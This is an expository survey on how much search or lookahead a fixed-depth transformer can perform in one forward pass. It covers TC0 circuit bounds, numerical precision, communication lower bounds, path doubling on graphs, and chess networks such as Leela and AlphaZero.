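# How much search a transformer of fixed depth can perform in one forward pass

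## Forward passes, search and circuits: the background

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input through a stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and so are the strongest networks that play chess without search. Designers choose the number of layers before training, and it stays the same for easy and hard inputs. A forward pass is one run of the input through the whole stack. In one pass, a language model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word), and a chess network produces a probability for each legal move. A search, by contrast, can continue for as long as there is time. How much search fits in one forward pass depends on which steps must wait for others, and the theory of circuits has exact terms for describing this.

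### What one layer does

The input is a sequence of n tokens. These are pieces of text in a language model, and the 64 squares of the board in the chess networks of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine usually called Leela. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. Each layer then turns the n vectors into n new ones.

It does so in two steps, which Kolaitis and Sengupta set out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The first step, attention, gathers information from other positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. The score between positions i and j is

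s(i, j) = (query of i · key of j) / √d,

where d is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one, and position i receives the average of all the values under those weights. In one chess position that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, use as an illustration, the attention from a white rook on c1 points to a pinned black knight on c5, so the rook's square receives information about the knight. The second step handles each position separately: a small network transforms the vector at position i with no access to any other position. Both steps add their results to the vector already there, which lets old information travel upward alongside the new.

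Layer 6 computes every query, key and value from the vectors that layer 5 produced. If the vector at square g6 comes to encode during layer 6 that a knight there would be lost, the other squares cannot use this until layer 7, because their attention in layer 6 draws on the output of layer 5. No layer feeds back into an earlier one during the pass, so a network of L layers can perform at most L rounds of gathering and processing, each building on the one before. The Leela network that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues inspected in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) has 15 layers. A language model can get more rounds by writing a chain of thought, intermediate tokens that it reads back in later passes.

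### Search with and without a program around the network

A search generates alternatives, follows their consequences, compares the outcomes and chooses. AlphaZero, the game-playing system that Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), does this with an ordinary program that calls a neural network. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The program builds a tree of positions in many rounds, called simulations. In each simulation, it starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, favoring those that the network rates as probable, that have led to good results so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The network then evaluates the position reached, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move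 along the path. After the last simulation, the program chooses a move according to how often it visited each first move. In chess, AlphaZero searched 80 thousand positions a second, or nearly five million in the one minute allowed per move in its match against the engine Stockfish.

Leela works the same way, and either system can also play without search by choosing the move its network rates highest. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two ways of playing, using 400 simulations per move for the search.

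| | Rating, network alone | Rating, 400 simulations | Puzzles solved, network alone | Puzzles solved, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |

The ratings use the Elo scale, on which the difference between two players predicts the score between them. By the standard formula, Leela with search would take about 96 per cent of the points against Leela without it, and AlphaZero about 98 per cent. Each simulation depends on the averages that earlier ones left behind, so the tree search adds hundreds of passes that largely have to follow one another. (Ruoss and colleagues describe this Leela network, called T82, as convolutional, which is an older design. Jenner and colleagues describe a T82 network with the same number of blocks as a transformer, and since they worked on its internals, theirs is the safer description.)

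A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and a search-free policy is a network that chooses each move in one forward pass, with no outside program exploring alternatives. Some players that researchers call "searchless" don't quite meet this definition. The best transformer of Ruoss and colleagues scores each legal move in a separate pass, and a program then picks the move with the highest score, which is a search one move deep. Monroe and colleagues found that their own network had a rating of 2374 when it picked the move in one pass and 2466 when a program ran it once per legal move, which took about 20 times the computation.

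Such ratings also depend on the opponents. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues earned 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and 2299 in a tournament against other programs. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) therefore write of "master" strength and avoid the common label "grandmaster", which they think goes beyond the evidence.

Strong play in a single pass does not establish that the network looks ahead. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Leela's network learns to match the share of visits that a tree search gave to each move, and a network can learn to match the result of a search without running one. Jenner and colleagues give the example of a knight fork, which is often a good move and has a recognisable shape on the board. The network can also fail to match what a search would find. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level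 Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows a position in which White can checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen. A newer Leela network gives that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. A program that tried every legal move would have found the mate.

Jenner and colleagues also distinguish lookahead from full search. Lookahead means following the consequences of moves, possibly along a single line of play, while full search also compares several lines. Their experiments tested only for lookahead.

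### Depth and size

Theorists establish what a forward pass could compute in principle by translating it into a circuit, a diagram of gates joined by wires that never form a loop. Each gate takes true-or-false inputs and gives one true-or-false output. An AND gate outputs true if all its inputs are true, an OR gate outputs true if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input.

A player has two possible moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. A small circuit can compute whether the player has a safe move, one that no reply refutes. Its input is four bits, each recording whether one reply refutes the move it answers. One OR gate joins the two bits for A and another joins the two bits for B, so each outputs true if some reply refutes its move. A NOT gate after each OR gate outputs true if the move is safe, and a last OR gate outputs true if at least one move is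 safe. The circuit's size, its number of gates, is five, and its depth, the longest chain of gates from an input to the output, is three.

With 30 moves and 30 replies to each, the same design needs 61 gates, and its depth is still three as long as one OR gate can take 30 inputs. Adding alternatives makes the circuit larger. Looking another move and reply ahead would make this design both larger and deeper.

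The size of a computation is the total amount of work, and its depth is the amount that must be done in sequence, however many people help. Depth can depend on how the computation is arranged. Someone who adds eight numbers by keeping a running total performs seven additions, and each has to wait for the one before, so the depth is seven. Four people working at once could add the numbers in pairs, then add the four sums in pairs, then add the last two. The size is still seven additions, but they take three rounds, so the depth is three. Adding 1,024 numbers this way takes 1,023 additions in ten rounds.

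A forward pass does many computations in parallel but few in sequence. Each layer updates all positions at once, and a longer input adds positions but not layers.

### Five classes of problems

A complexity class is a set of problems solvable within stated limits as the input length n grows. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a class defined by circuits uses a family of them, one for each n, together with a simple rule for constructing them. Without the rule, the circuits could have answers built in for problems that no algorithm can solve. In the first three classes below, the circuits have polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

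AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, where AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. One example is adding two binary numbers, which requires the same depth however long the numbers are.

TC0 circuits also have constant depth, but they can use majority gates, which output true when more than half of their inputs are true. These gates allow the circuits to count. Problems in TC0 include deciding which of two candidates won an election, sorting a list and multiplying two numbers. TC0 is the most important class for transformers because, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass.

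In NC1 each gate takes at most two inputs, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of n, as it did in the addition by pairs. For example, an NC1 circuit can take a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges five cups in a row, and decide whether every cup ends up where it started. It merges neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merges the results, and finishes in about log n rounds. Majority gates can add a list of numbers in constant depth, but nobody knows how to solve the cup problem with them in constant depth.

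NL is the class of problems that can be solved by a machine that may guess and has memory proportional to the logarithm of n. The machine solves a problem if some sequence of guesses leads it to "yes" exactly when the correct answer is yes. The standard example is deciding whether a route leads from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. The machine guesses each turn and needs to store only its current junction and a step counter.

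P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Computing the output of a given circuit on given inputs is in P, because a computer can evaluate the gates in order. No known method can do this for arbitrary circuits in a small number of parallel rounds.

Each class contains the ones before it:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ NL ⊆ P.

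Mathematicians have proved that the first step is strict, since AC0 circuits cannot compute majority, but they have not proved this for the other steps. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, and *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) flags each result that rests on a belief of this sort. When Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote their survey in August 2026, no one had even ruled out that TC0 equals P. A partial explanation for the lack of progress is that, if factoring certain large numbers is as hard as cryptographers suppose, a broad family of proof methods known as natural proofs cannot separate TC0 from NC1.

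Completeness makes these beliefs useful by letting us apply them to specific problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it by a much weaker computation. The translation has to be weak because otherwise it could solve the problem itself. Route-finding on one-way streets is complete for NL. A machine whose memory is a few times log n bits can be in only polynomially many states. If each state is a junction and each permitted step is a one-way street, the machine can reach "yes" exactly when there is a route there from its starting state. The five-cup problem is complete for NC1, and circuit evaluation is complete for P. If a constant-depth family of TC0 circuits solved the route problem, all of NL would be in TC0. So a claim that some transformer finds routes in one pass, on maps of every size, would contradict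 what most theorists believe, but not a theorem.

These results concern what happens as inputs grow. No circuit class rules out perfect play at chess on the ordinary board, because the number of positions is finite and an enormous lookup table of constant depth could cover them all. Strobl and colleagues defend the abstraction by arguing that the inputs of real models keep getting longer and that some of the predicted difficulties appear at modest lengths. Their example is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. In the experiments they cite, transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. But parity is in TC0, and the same survey lists a hand-built transformer that recognises it. What a network of a given depth could compute is a separate question from what training makes it learn, and both differ from what researchers have observed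 trained networks do.

A network's lookahead horizon is the number of future steps whose consequences it works out within one forward pass and uses to make its choice. The question is how long this horizon can be for a given number of layers. The intermediate results of such a lookahead would exist only as vectors, never as text or moves on a board. The number of layers alone doesn't determine the horizon, because one layer might cover several steps, one step might take several layers, and the network might not learn to use its full capacity.

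Ruoss and colleagues trained chess transformers with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 per cent with 2 layers, 40.5 with 4, 79.5 with 8, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. Depth helped up to a point, but accuracy stopped improving by about 16 layers. The deeper networks were also narrower, so the plateau could mean either that more serial steps did not help on these puzzles or that the lost width cancelled their benefit.

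## Why a fixed number of layers confines a transformer to constant-depth circuits

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows how to convert any transformer that meets its assumptions into a set of circuits, one for each input length, that give the same output as a forward pass. The circuits get larger as the input gets longer, but their depth stays the same because the transformer has a fixed number of layers. They use threshold gates, which output true if at least (or at most) some number k of their inputs are true. Threshold gates have the same power as majority gates in constant-depth circuits, so such a transformer can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass.

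### The proof

The theorem assumes that the number of layers, d, stays fixed as the input length n grows. It also assumes log precision, meaning that everything the network stores at one position after a layer fits into c log n bits, where c is a constant. Ten bits are enough to number 1,024 tokens, and in general log n bits can identify one position in the input. Each position can therefore store a few pointers to other positions, but not a copy of a long input.

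The proof replaces each part of the network with a circuit, mainly by using lookup tables. A function of c log n bits has only n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can list them all. With n = 1,024 tokens and c = 2, for example, the function takes 20 bits and its table has about a million rows. The circuit's first level uses NOT gates to negate the input bits. The second has one AND gate for each possible input, which outputs true on that input alone. The third has one OR gate for each output bit, which combines the AND gates for the inputs on which that bit should be true. The circuit therefore has depth three, whatever function it computes.

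Tables like this can compute the attention score between two positions, or the new vector at one position. A table for the average that attention computes would need about n^(cn) rows, because the average depends on all n positions at once, so the circuit has to add the numbers instead. The network stores each number as a whole number times a power of two. The circuit multiplies them all by one large power of two to make them whole, adds them exactly, and rounds the total to the length of the original numbers. The whole numbers have length at most polynomial in n, and threshold circuits of constant depth can add n numbers of that length. Let s be the depth of this summation circuit.

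In each layer, the circuit computes the scores (depth 3), adds them up (s), weights each vector by its share of the total (3), adds the weighted vectors (s) and combines the results with the position's old vector (3). It does this for all positions and all attention heads at the same time. One more table, of depth 3, converts the tokens into vectors at the start. The total depth is

3 + (9 + 2s)d.

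For a network of 15 layers this is 138 + 30s, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million.

The theorem describes how the computation grows, and although its circuits are of polynomial size, nobody could build them for a real model. A network that stored a thousand 16-bit numbers at each position would have 16,000 bits there. For an input of a million tokens, log n is about 20, so c would be 800, and the table for a single position would have n^800 rows.

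Merrill and Sabharwal also show that one program can write out the circuit for any n, using memory proportional to log n. The program uses a counter to go through the rows of each table and computes the output for each row. This works only if the functions inside the network can also be computed in that much memory, which is the theorem's remaining assumption. The existence of such a program is called uniformity, and it keeps circuits from having answers built in. For example, no algorithm can take a string of n ones and decide, for every n, whether the nth computer program ever stops. A circuit family without uniformity can, because each circuit only has to output one fixed bit. Several earlier bounds on transformers lacked uniformity, which made it hard to compare them with classes of algorithms such as P.

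### Precision, rounding and width

Precision determines whether a network can count over long inputs. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that store every number in a constant number of bits, as real hardware does, and round after each addition. With this rounding, a running count eventually stops increasing. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, a count that goes up by ones stops at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and the sum rounds back down.

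Li and colleagues treat the running total as a machine with finitely many states, one for each number the format can represent. Adding the same number to two totals and rounding the results never makes the smaller one exceed the larger. They prove that a machine with this property cannot cycle through its states the way a machine tracking odd and even does, and that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate all such machines. With constant precision, one forward pass can therefore solve only problems in AC0, even if the length of the vectors grows polynomially with n.

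With log precision, the proofs depend on when the network rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal let it add all n numbers exactly and round once at the end. Li and colleagues object that real machines round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). The standard circuits for adding many numbers rely on being able to regroup them. Li and colleagues recovered the TC0 bound with rounding at every step for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, but left the question open for floating-point numbers.

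Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, proved that the TC0 bound still holds when a network's numbers have polynomially many bits, again with one rounding per sum. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply and divide such numbers, and they can approximate the exponential function in softmax by adding the first terms of its Taylor series. Chiang also proved the bound for exact arithmetic in a simplified transformer whose attention averages only the positions with the highest score. Each layer of that network can make its fractions about n times longer, so after L layers they have up to about n^L times as many bits as at the start, which is polynomial only because L is fixed.

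| Bits per number | Rounding of sums | Length of vectors | Upper bound for one pass | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | After each addition | Polynomial in n | AC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Log n, fixed-point | After each addition | Polynomial in n | TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| Log n, floating-point | After each addition | Polynomial in n | Open in 2024 | Li and colleagues |
| Log n | Once, at the end | Constant | TC0 | Merrill and Sabharwal |
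| Polynomial in n | Once, at the end | Constant | TC0 | Chiang |

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that a network using fixed-point numbers stays within TC0 even with both polynomial width and polynomial precision, and that no polynomial width makes up for constant precision. Letting the number of layers grow with log n does raise the limit, because the circuits get deeper too, and the network can then find routes through graphs of any size.

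### Long routes and long lists of permutations

If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve the route problem on every map of one-way streets, then by the theorem TC0 circuits could too. Because the problem is complete for NL, TC0, NC1 and NL would then be equal.

If the two classes are different, every such transformer gives a wrong answer for at least one graph at infinitely many sizes. If it failed at only finitely many sizes, lookup tables could correct those errors without making the depth grow. *Let Me Think!* (2025) derives the same limit from Chiang's theorem. It presents the limit as evidence, not proof, that transformers cannot decide directly whether two points in a graph are connected, because no one has proved that the classes are different.

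The five-cup problem, which mathematicians call the word problem of the group S5, has a similar role for NC1. It resembles following a line of play because each rearrangement of the cups acts on the result of the earlier ones.

David Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem is complete for NC1, by showing that permutations can be used to compute logic gates. He represented "true" by a permutation that moves all five cups around in a cycle, and "false" by leaving them in place. To compute the AND of two bits, he used a cycle a for one bit and a different cycle b for the other, and performed a, b, a backwards and b backwards, in that order. If either bit is false, its two steps do nothing and the other two cancel out. If both are true and a and b are well chosen, the result is a new five-cup cycle, which can represent "true" at the next gate. Each level of gates makes the list of permutations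 four times longer, so a circuit of logarithmic depth becomes a list of polynomial length. The method fails with four cups because everything cancels after a few levels.

Li and colleagues combine Barrington's theorem with their own bound to show that, if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer of fixed depth and log precision solves the five-cup problem in one pass, even with vectors of polynomial length. They also trained networks to compose such permutations. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than guessing among five numbers. Shallow networks did learn addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, at moderate lengths. For both tasks, they supplied the partial results as extra training labels. The contrast fits the theory, but a network can also fail to learn a method it has enough layers to carry out.

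Both exclusions depend on unproved separations. The exclusion for routes is safer because it needs only TC0 ≠ NL, which would follow from TC0 ≠ NC1.

For networks with constant precision, neither exclusion needs a conjecture, because mathematicians have proved that AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, which is whether a string has an even number of ones. Both problems can encode parity. With cups, each 1 becomes a swap of the same two cups and each 0 becomes no change, so the cups end up where they started exactly when the number of ones is even. With a map, the junctions form an even row and an odd row, and the streets stay within their row at each 0 and cross to the other row at each 1. A route then leads from the start of the even row to its end exactly when the number of ones is even. A constant-precision transformer that solved either problem at every length would therefore compute parity,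 which is impossible. Real models do have constant precision, but the argument doesn't give the length at which a 16-bit model must start to fail.

Planning is another exception on Merrill and Sabharwal's list of excluded problems. A planner receives a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and must decide whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal. The general problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Uniform TC0 circuits can be evaluated with logarithmic memory, which is provably not enough to solve every problem in PSPACE. So no transformer covered by the theorem solves general planning in one pass. But this exclusion reveals little about depth in particular, because no known algorithm solves general planning in polynomial time either.

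### Lower bounds without conjectures

Another kind of proof relies on how much information attention can carry, rather than on complexity classes. Suppose Alice has a list of M bits and sends one message to Bob, who must then give the value of the bit at a position only he knows. The message must be about M bits long, because Alice doesn't know which bit Bob will need.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) applies this to a single layer performing one step of graph search, which is finding the unique child that an outgoing edge leads to. Alice's bits determine the M edges of a graph, and Bob's position determines which edge the answer depends on. Because attention computes a weighted average, Alice only needs to send a sum of weighted values and a sum of weights for each attention head. Her message has about W bits, where W is the number of heads times the length of each head's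 vectors times the bits per number, so W must grow in proportion to M.

This counting argument fails if numbers can have infinitely many digits, because one number could then encode the whole list. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) uses another method to show that a single layer with short vectors and a small output network cannot read a position from the input and then look up the entry there, however precise its numbers are.

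For more than one layer, the first unconditional bound came from Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*. Their task, sequential function composition, consists of L lookups in L tables. The number found in one table, together with part of a query, determines which entry to read in the next. The proof concerns decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The tables appear in reverse order and the query comes at the end, so the tokens that describe the final table cannot know which of their entries will matter. With L + 1 layers, the last token can make one lookup after another, and W need only grow as a power of log n. With L layers, the network fails whenever

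W ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

To prove this, Chen and colleagues model the network as a conversation among players, each holding one part of the input, with one round per layer. Players with later parts receive short messages from players with earlier parts, who remember nothing the later players told them. The proof shows that after each round, a large set of possible tables would have produced the same messages. After L rounds, the player who has to answer cannot distinguish two versions of the final table that differ in the entry it needs, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

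The bound needs no conjecture, but it is far weaker in other ways. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even for a tiny two-layer network with W = 1,000, the bound guarantees failure only on inputs of at least 10^768 tokens. The tables must also differ greatly in length, with the final one by far the longest. The result also depends on one-way attention. In an encoder, where every token can attend to every other, as the squares do in Leela's network, about log L layers are enough for the same task.

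Nobody has proved a comparable bound for encoders, because doing so would also settle an open question about circuits. Chen and colleagues show that encoders can efficiently simulate circuits of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are true. A proof that some task requires W to grow as even a small power of n in an 18-layer encoder would therefore also prove that symmetric circuits of depth three need a number of wires that grows faster than n to solve that task. Nobody has proved this for any explicit problem. The known lower bounds for TC0 circuits don't help either, because they barely exceed n wires, while simulating a single attention layer already takes about n² wires.

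Later work has mostly extended the method to other architectures and problems. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) uses the same communication model to bound the width of decoders with a constant number of layers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) considers networks that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less computation and condenses earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. At small widths, L − 1 layers of ordinary attention cannot compose L functions, even with 2^(3L²) layers of linear attention after each one. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) covers state-space models, which read the input in order and keep a running summary. If such a model has too few layers, the summary must grow in proportion to the length of the tables, a much stronger requirement than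 the one for transformers, even if the model is allowed to err with a probability of one third.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) adapts a technique from circuit theory. The technique fixes part of the input so that the bottom layer becomes unnecessary, then repeats this for the next layer. It works only if each attention head attends to a single position, which makes the network much weaker than a real transformer.

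Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. The results for linear attention and state-space models support this for function composition but do not prove it in general.

### From TC0 to "no search"

The theorem that confines transformers to TC0 concerns inputs that grow without limit, so even if search lies outside TC0, it doesn't follow that a language model cannot search within a forward pass. At a fixed context length, as with chess on the ordinary board, a lookup table of depth three could contain every right answer. A map with ten junctions has 90 possible one-way streets, so a table for all such maps would have 2^90 rows, or about 10^27. No real network could store that table, but because it exists in principle, a limit on depth alone excludes nothing at a fixed length. A useful limit on a finite model must combine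 depth with size, and theorists have hardly any that are strong enough to matter in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves warn that transformers may easily solve the excluded problems when the input is short.

The theorem also concerns perfect accuracy, so a network that was wrong on one map in a billion would not count as solving the problem, even though it would find routes very well. Limits on average accuracy, the subject of *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), need a separate argument. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is to relate such formal results to the behaviour of trained models.

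A transformer of constant depth can still do a good deal of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d written out in its input. It uses two layers for each level of gates. One layer copies to each pointer the value of the gate it points to, and the other counts each gate's true inputs and compares the count with the gate's threshold. Six layers would be enough for the circuit that checks whether a player has a safe move, even with 30 moves to consider instead of two.

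Even AC0 circuits can search a fixed distance ahead. Suppose a map has 100 junctions and the question is whether a route of exactly three streets leads from A to B. The route has two intermediate junctions, so there are 100 × 100 possibilities. A circuit can check each with one AND gate and join the results with one OR gate, so its depth is two. For any fixed number of steps k on a map with n junctions, the same design needs about n^(k−1) gates. Route-finding is thought to lie outside TC0 only when the route's length can grow with the map. If that is correct, a network with a fixed number of layers cannot have a route-finding method that works on maps of every size, but it may have one that works up to some distance.

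However, checking every route separately soon becomes impossible. Checking all five-step routes on the same map takes 100 million AND gates, and checking all ten-step routes takes 10^18, a million times the number of weights in a trillion-parameter model. To search ten steps ahead, a network has to compute parts of routes and reuse them in later layers.

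## How many layers it takes to look a given distance ahead on a graph

Suppose the input lists every one-way street on a map, and a network has to work out where a route leads. If it follows one street per layer, a route of k streets takes about k layers. If each layer instead joins short pieces of route into longer ones, all over the map at once, about log₂ k layers are enough. This second method, called path doubling, is a standard technique in parallel computing.

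### One edge per layer, or twice as far each time

Suppose a graph has nine junctions, numbered 0 to 8, with a street from each one to the next. A network that follows one street per layer can store the current junction at a single token. Layer 1 looks up the street from junction 0 and stores 1, layer 2 looks up the street from junction 1 and stores 2, and the network reaches junction 8 after eight layers.

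A transformer can also look ahead on graphs whose paths branch. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks*, construct a transformer with one token per node, where each token starts with a list of its node's edges. The network extends all the walks it has counted by one edge at a time, and uses a number of layers proportional to k to count the walks of exactly k edges between every pair of nodes. The length of its vectors is proportional to the number of nodes.

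In the simplest form of path doubling, each junction's token stores one number, which identifies the junction it points to. At the start, each junction points to the next one, except that junction 8 points to itself. In each round, every token looks up the number stored at the junction it points to and replaces its own number with that one.

| Junction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
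| At the start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| After round 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The token for junction 0 reads from junction 1 in the first round, from junction 2 in the second and from junction 4 in the third. The last jump covers four streets because junction 4 by then points four streets ahead. One attention layer can carry out one round, using the number each token stores as its query and value, and the token's own number as its key.

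The computation takes 27 lookups instead of eight, but only three have to happen one after another. Each additional round doubles the distance, so 10 rounds cover 1,024 streets and 20 rounds cover more than a million.

Joining more than two pieces per round saves further rounds, but the number of gates rises steeply. Suppose a map has 100 junctions and a circuit must decide whether a route of at most 64 streets leads from A to B. The circuit can check all possible routes in one stage. It can also use two stages, first finding every pair of junctions at most eight streets apart, then treating each pair as joined by one long street and looking for a route of at most eight long streets. Each stage has depth two, with one level of AND gates and one of OR gates.

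| Stages | Streets joined per stage | Depth | AND gates, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2 | 10^126 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 10^18 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 × 10^10 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 5 million |

Chen, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Near-optimal small-depth lower bounds for small distance connectivity*, proved that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot do much better than this. For a map of n junctions and routes of up to k streets, where k is at most n^(1/5), a circuit of depth d needs at least

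n^(c · k^(1/d) / d)

gates, for some constant c. So the depth of a polynomial-size circuit must grow at least as fast as log k / log log k, which is only slightly slower than the 2 log k of path doubling. The proof uses no conjecture. Since such circuits can simulate constant-precision transformers layer by layer, these networks also need a number of layers that grows nearly as fast as log k, even if their width is polynomial. The theorem does not cover log-precision transformers, which can count.

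### Chains of lookups

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied path doubling in decoder-only transformers, where no token can attend to a later one. In their k-hop task, the network finds the last earlier occurrence of the current letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this k times. In the sequence

b a e b c a b e b d e a

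the final letter is a. The previous a has a b after it, so the one-hop answer is b. The last b before that one has a c after it, so the two-hop answer is c.

A transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers can provably follow k hops, where the brackets mean rounding down. Each layer needs only one attention head, and the vectors do not have to get longer as the sequence does. Six layers are enough for 16 hops and eleven for 1,000.

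They also trained transformers with two to six layers on sequences of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. Those with four, five and six layers learned to make about 4, 8 and 16 hops, as the formula predicts. Many of their attention patterns matched the intermediate jumps in the proof. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary as state-space models do, cannot use this shortcut, so to make k hops it needs either at least k layers or a summary whose length grows in proportion to N/k^6, where N is the length of the sequence.

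Whether a transformer could manage with far fewer than log k layers depends on a conjecture about computer clusters. In the conjecture's setting, many machines exchange messages in rounds, and each has too little memory for the whole input. They must determine whether a graph is one cycle of N nodes or two separate cycles of N/2 nodes. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so the machines can't tell them apart from any small part of the graph. According to the conjecture, the number of rounds they need grows at least in proportion to log N.

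Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky showed that such a cluster can simulate a narrow transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. A narrow transformer that solved the k-hop task in far fewer than log k layers would therefore give the cluster a method fast enough to contradict the conjecture. This argument applies when k grows as a power of N, up to the square root of N, and when the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than k. It shows how fast the number of layers must grow, but not the exact minimum.

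Path doubling is compatible with the unconditional bound of Chen and colleagues, under which a narrow decoder needs more than L layers for L lookups, because the two results concern different tasks. In the k-hop task, each token's pointer depends only on earlier tokens, so the network can combine two jumps before determining whether they are needed. In Chen and colleagues' task, each lookup also needs part of the final query, so a decoder cannot combine the lookups early. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that proving an unconditional bound for plain chains of lookups appears to be an open problem.

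### Maps with branches

When several streets leave a junction, the network has to keep track of every junction within reach, so one pointer is no longer enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, do this with one token for every pair of nodes and one for every triple. For a graph of n nodes, the input starts with the n² pair tokens, which record which edges exist, followed by the n³ triple tokens, which are padding with no content and serve as working space.

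Each doubling takes two layers. In the first, the token for the triple (i, k, j) checks whether the network has already found a route from i to k and one from k to j. In the second, the token for the pair (i, j) checks whether any k passed this test. If the network had found all routes of up to eight edges before these two layers, it has all routes of up to 16 afterwards. Seventeen layers at the start assign the tokens to pairs and triples, and one layer at the end reads out the answer, so the total is

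18 + 2⌈log n⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for any graph of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers for any graph of up to 2.1 billion. But the construction needs about two million padding tokens for 128 nodes and about 10^28 for 2.1 billion. On large graphs the obstacle is size, not depth.

A single layer can also more than double the distance covered. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified, attention-only transformer on undirected graphs, where every edge can be followed both ways. Suppose each node's token already holds the set of all nodes within distance r. The attention score between two nodes is positive if their sets overlap, which can happen when the nodes are up to 2r apart. The first node then receives everything in the second node's set, which reaches another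 r. Each layer therefore triples the distance covered, so L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L.

They proved that this limit is exact if the weights cannot be negative. An L-layer network with any such weights fails on some graph with two nodes 3^L + 1 edges apart. Their trained two- and three-layer networks were reliable only for nodes up to 9 and 27 edges apart, respectively. The vectors also double in length with every layer, so a ten-layer network would need about two million numbers per token for a graph of 1,000 nodes.

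Directed edges make the problem harder for narrow networks. In *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) sort graph problems into three families according to the network they require. They measure input size as N, the number of nodes plus edges.

| Family | Examples | Layers that are enough | Width that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
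| Retrieval | Counting nodes, checking whether an edge exists | 1 | Proportional to log N |
| Parallelizable | Undirected connectivity, finding cycles | Proportional to log N | Any small power of N |
| Search | Shortest paths, reachability along one-way edges | Proportional to log N | Slightly more than √N |

In an undirected graph, all the nodes in a connected region can share one label, and the network can merge two regions joined by an edge. With one-way edges, two neighbouring nodes may reach quite different sets of nodes, so a shared label would lose information. Looking ahead usually means following one-way edges, since many actions cannot be undone. If N is a million, √N is 1,000, while N^0.1 is about 4.

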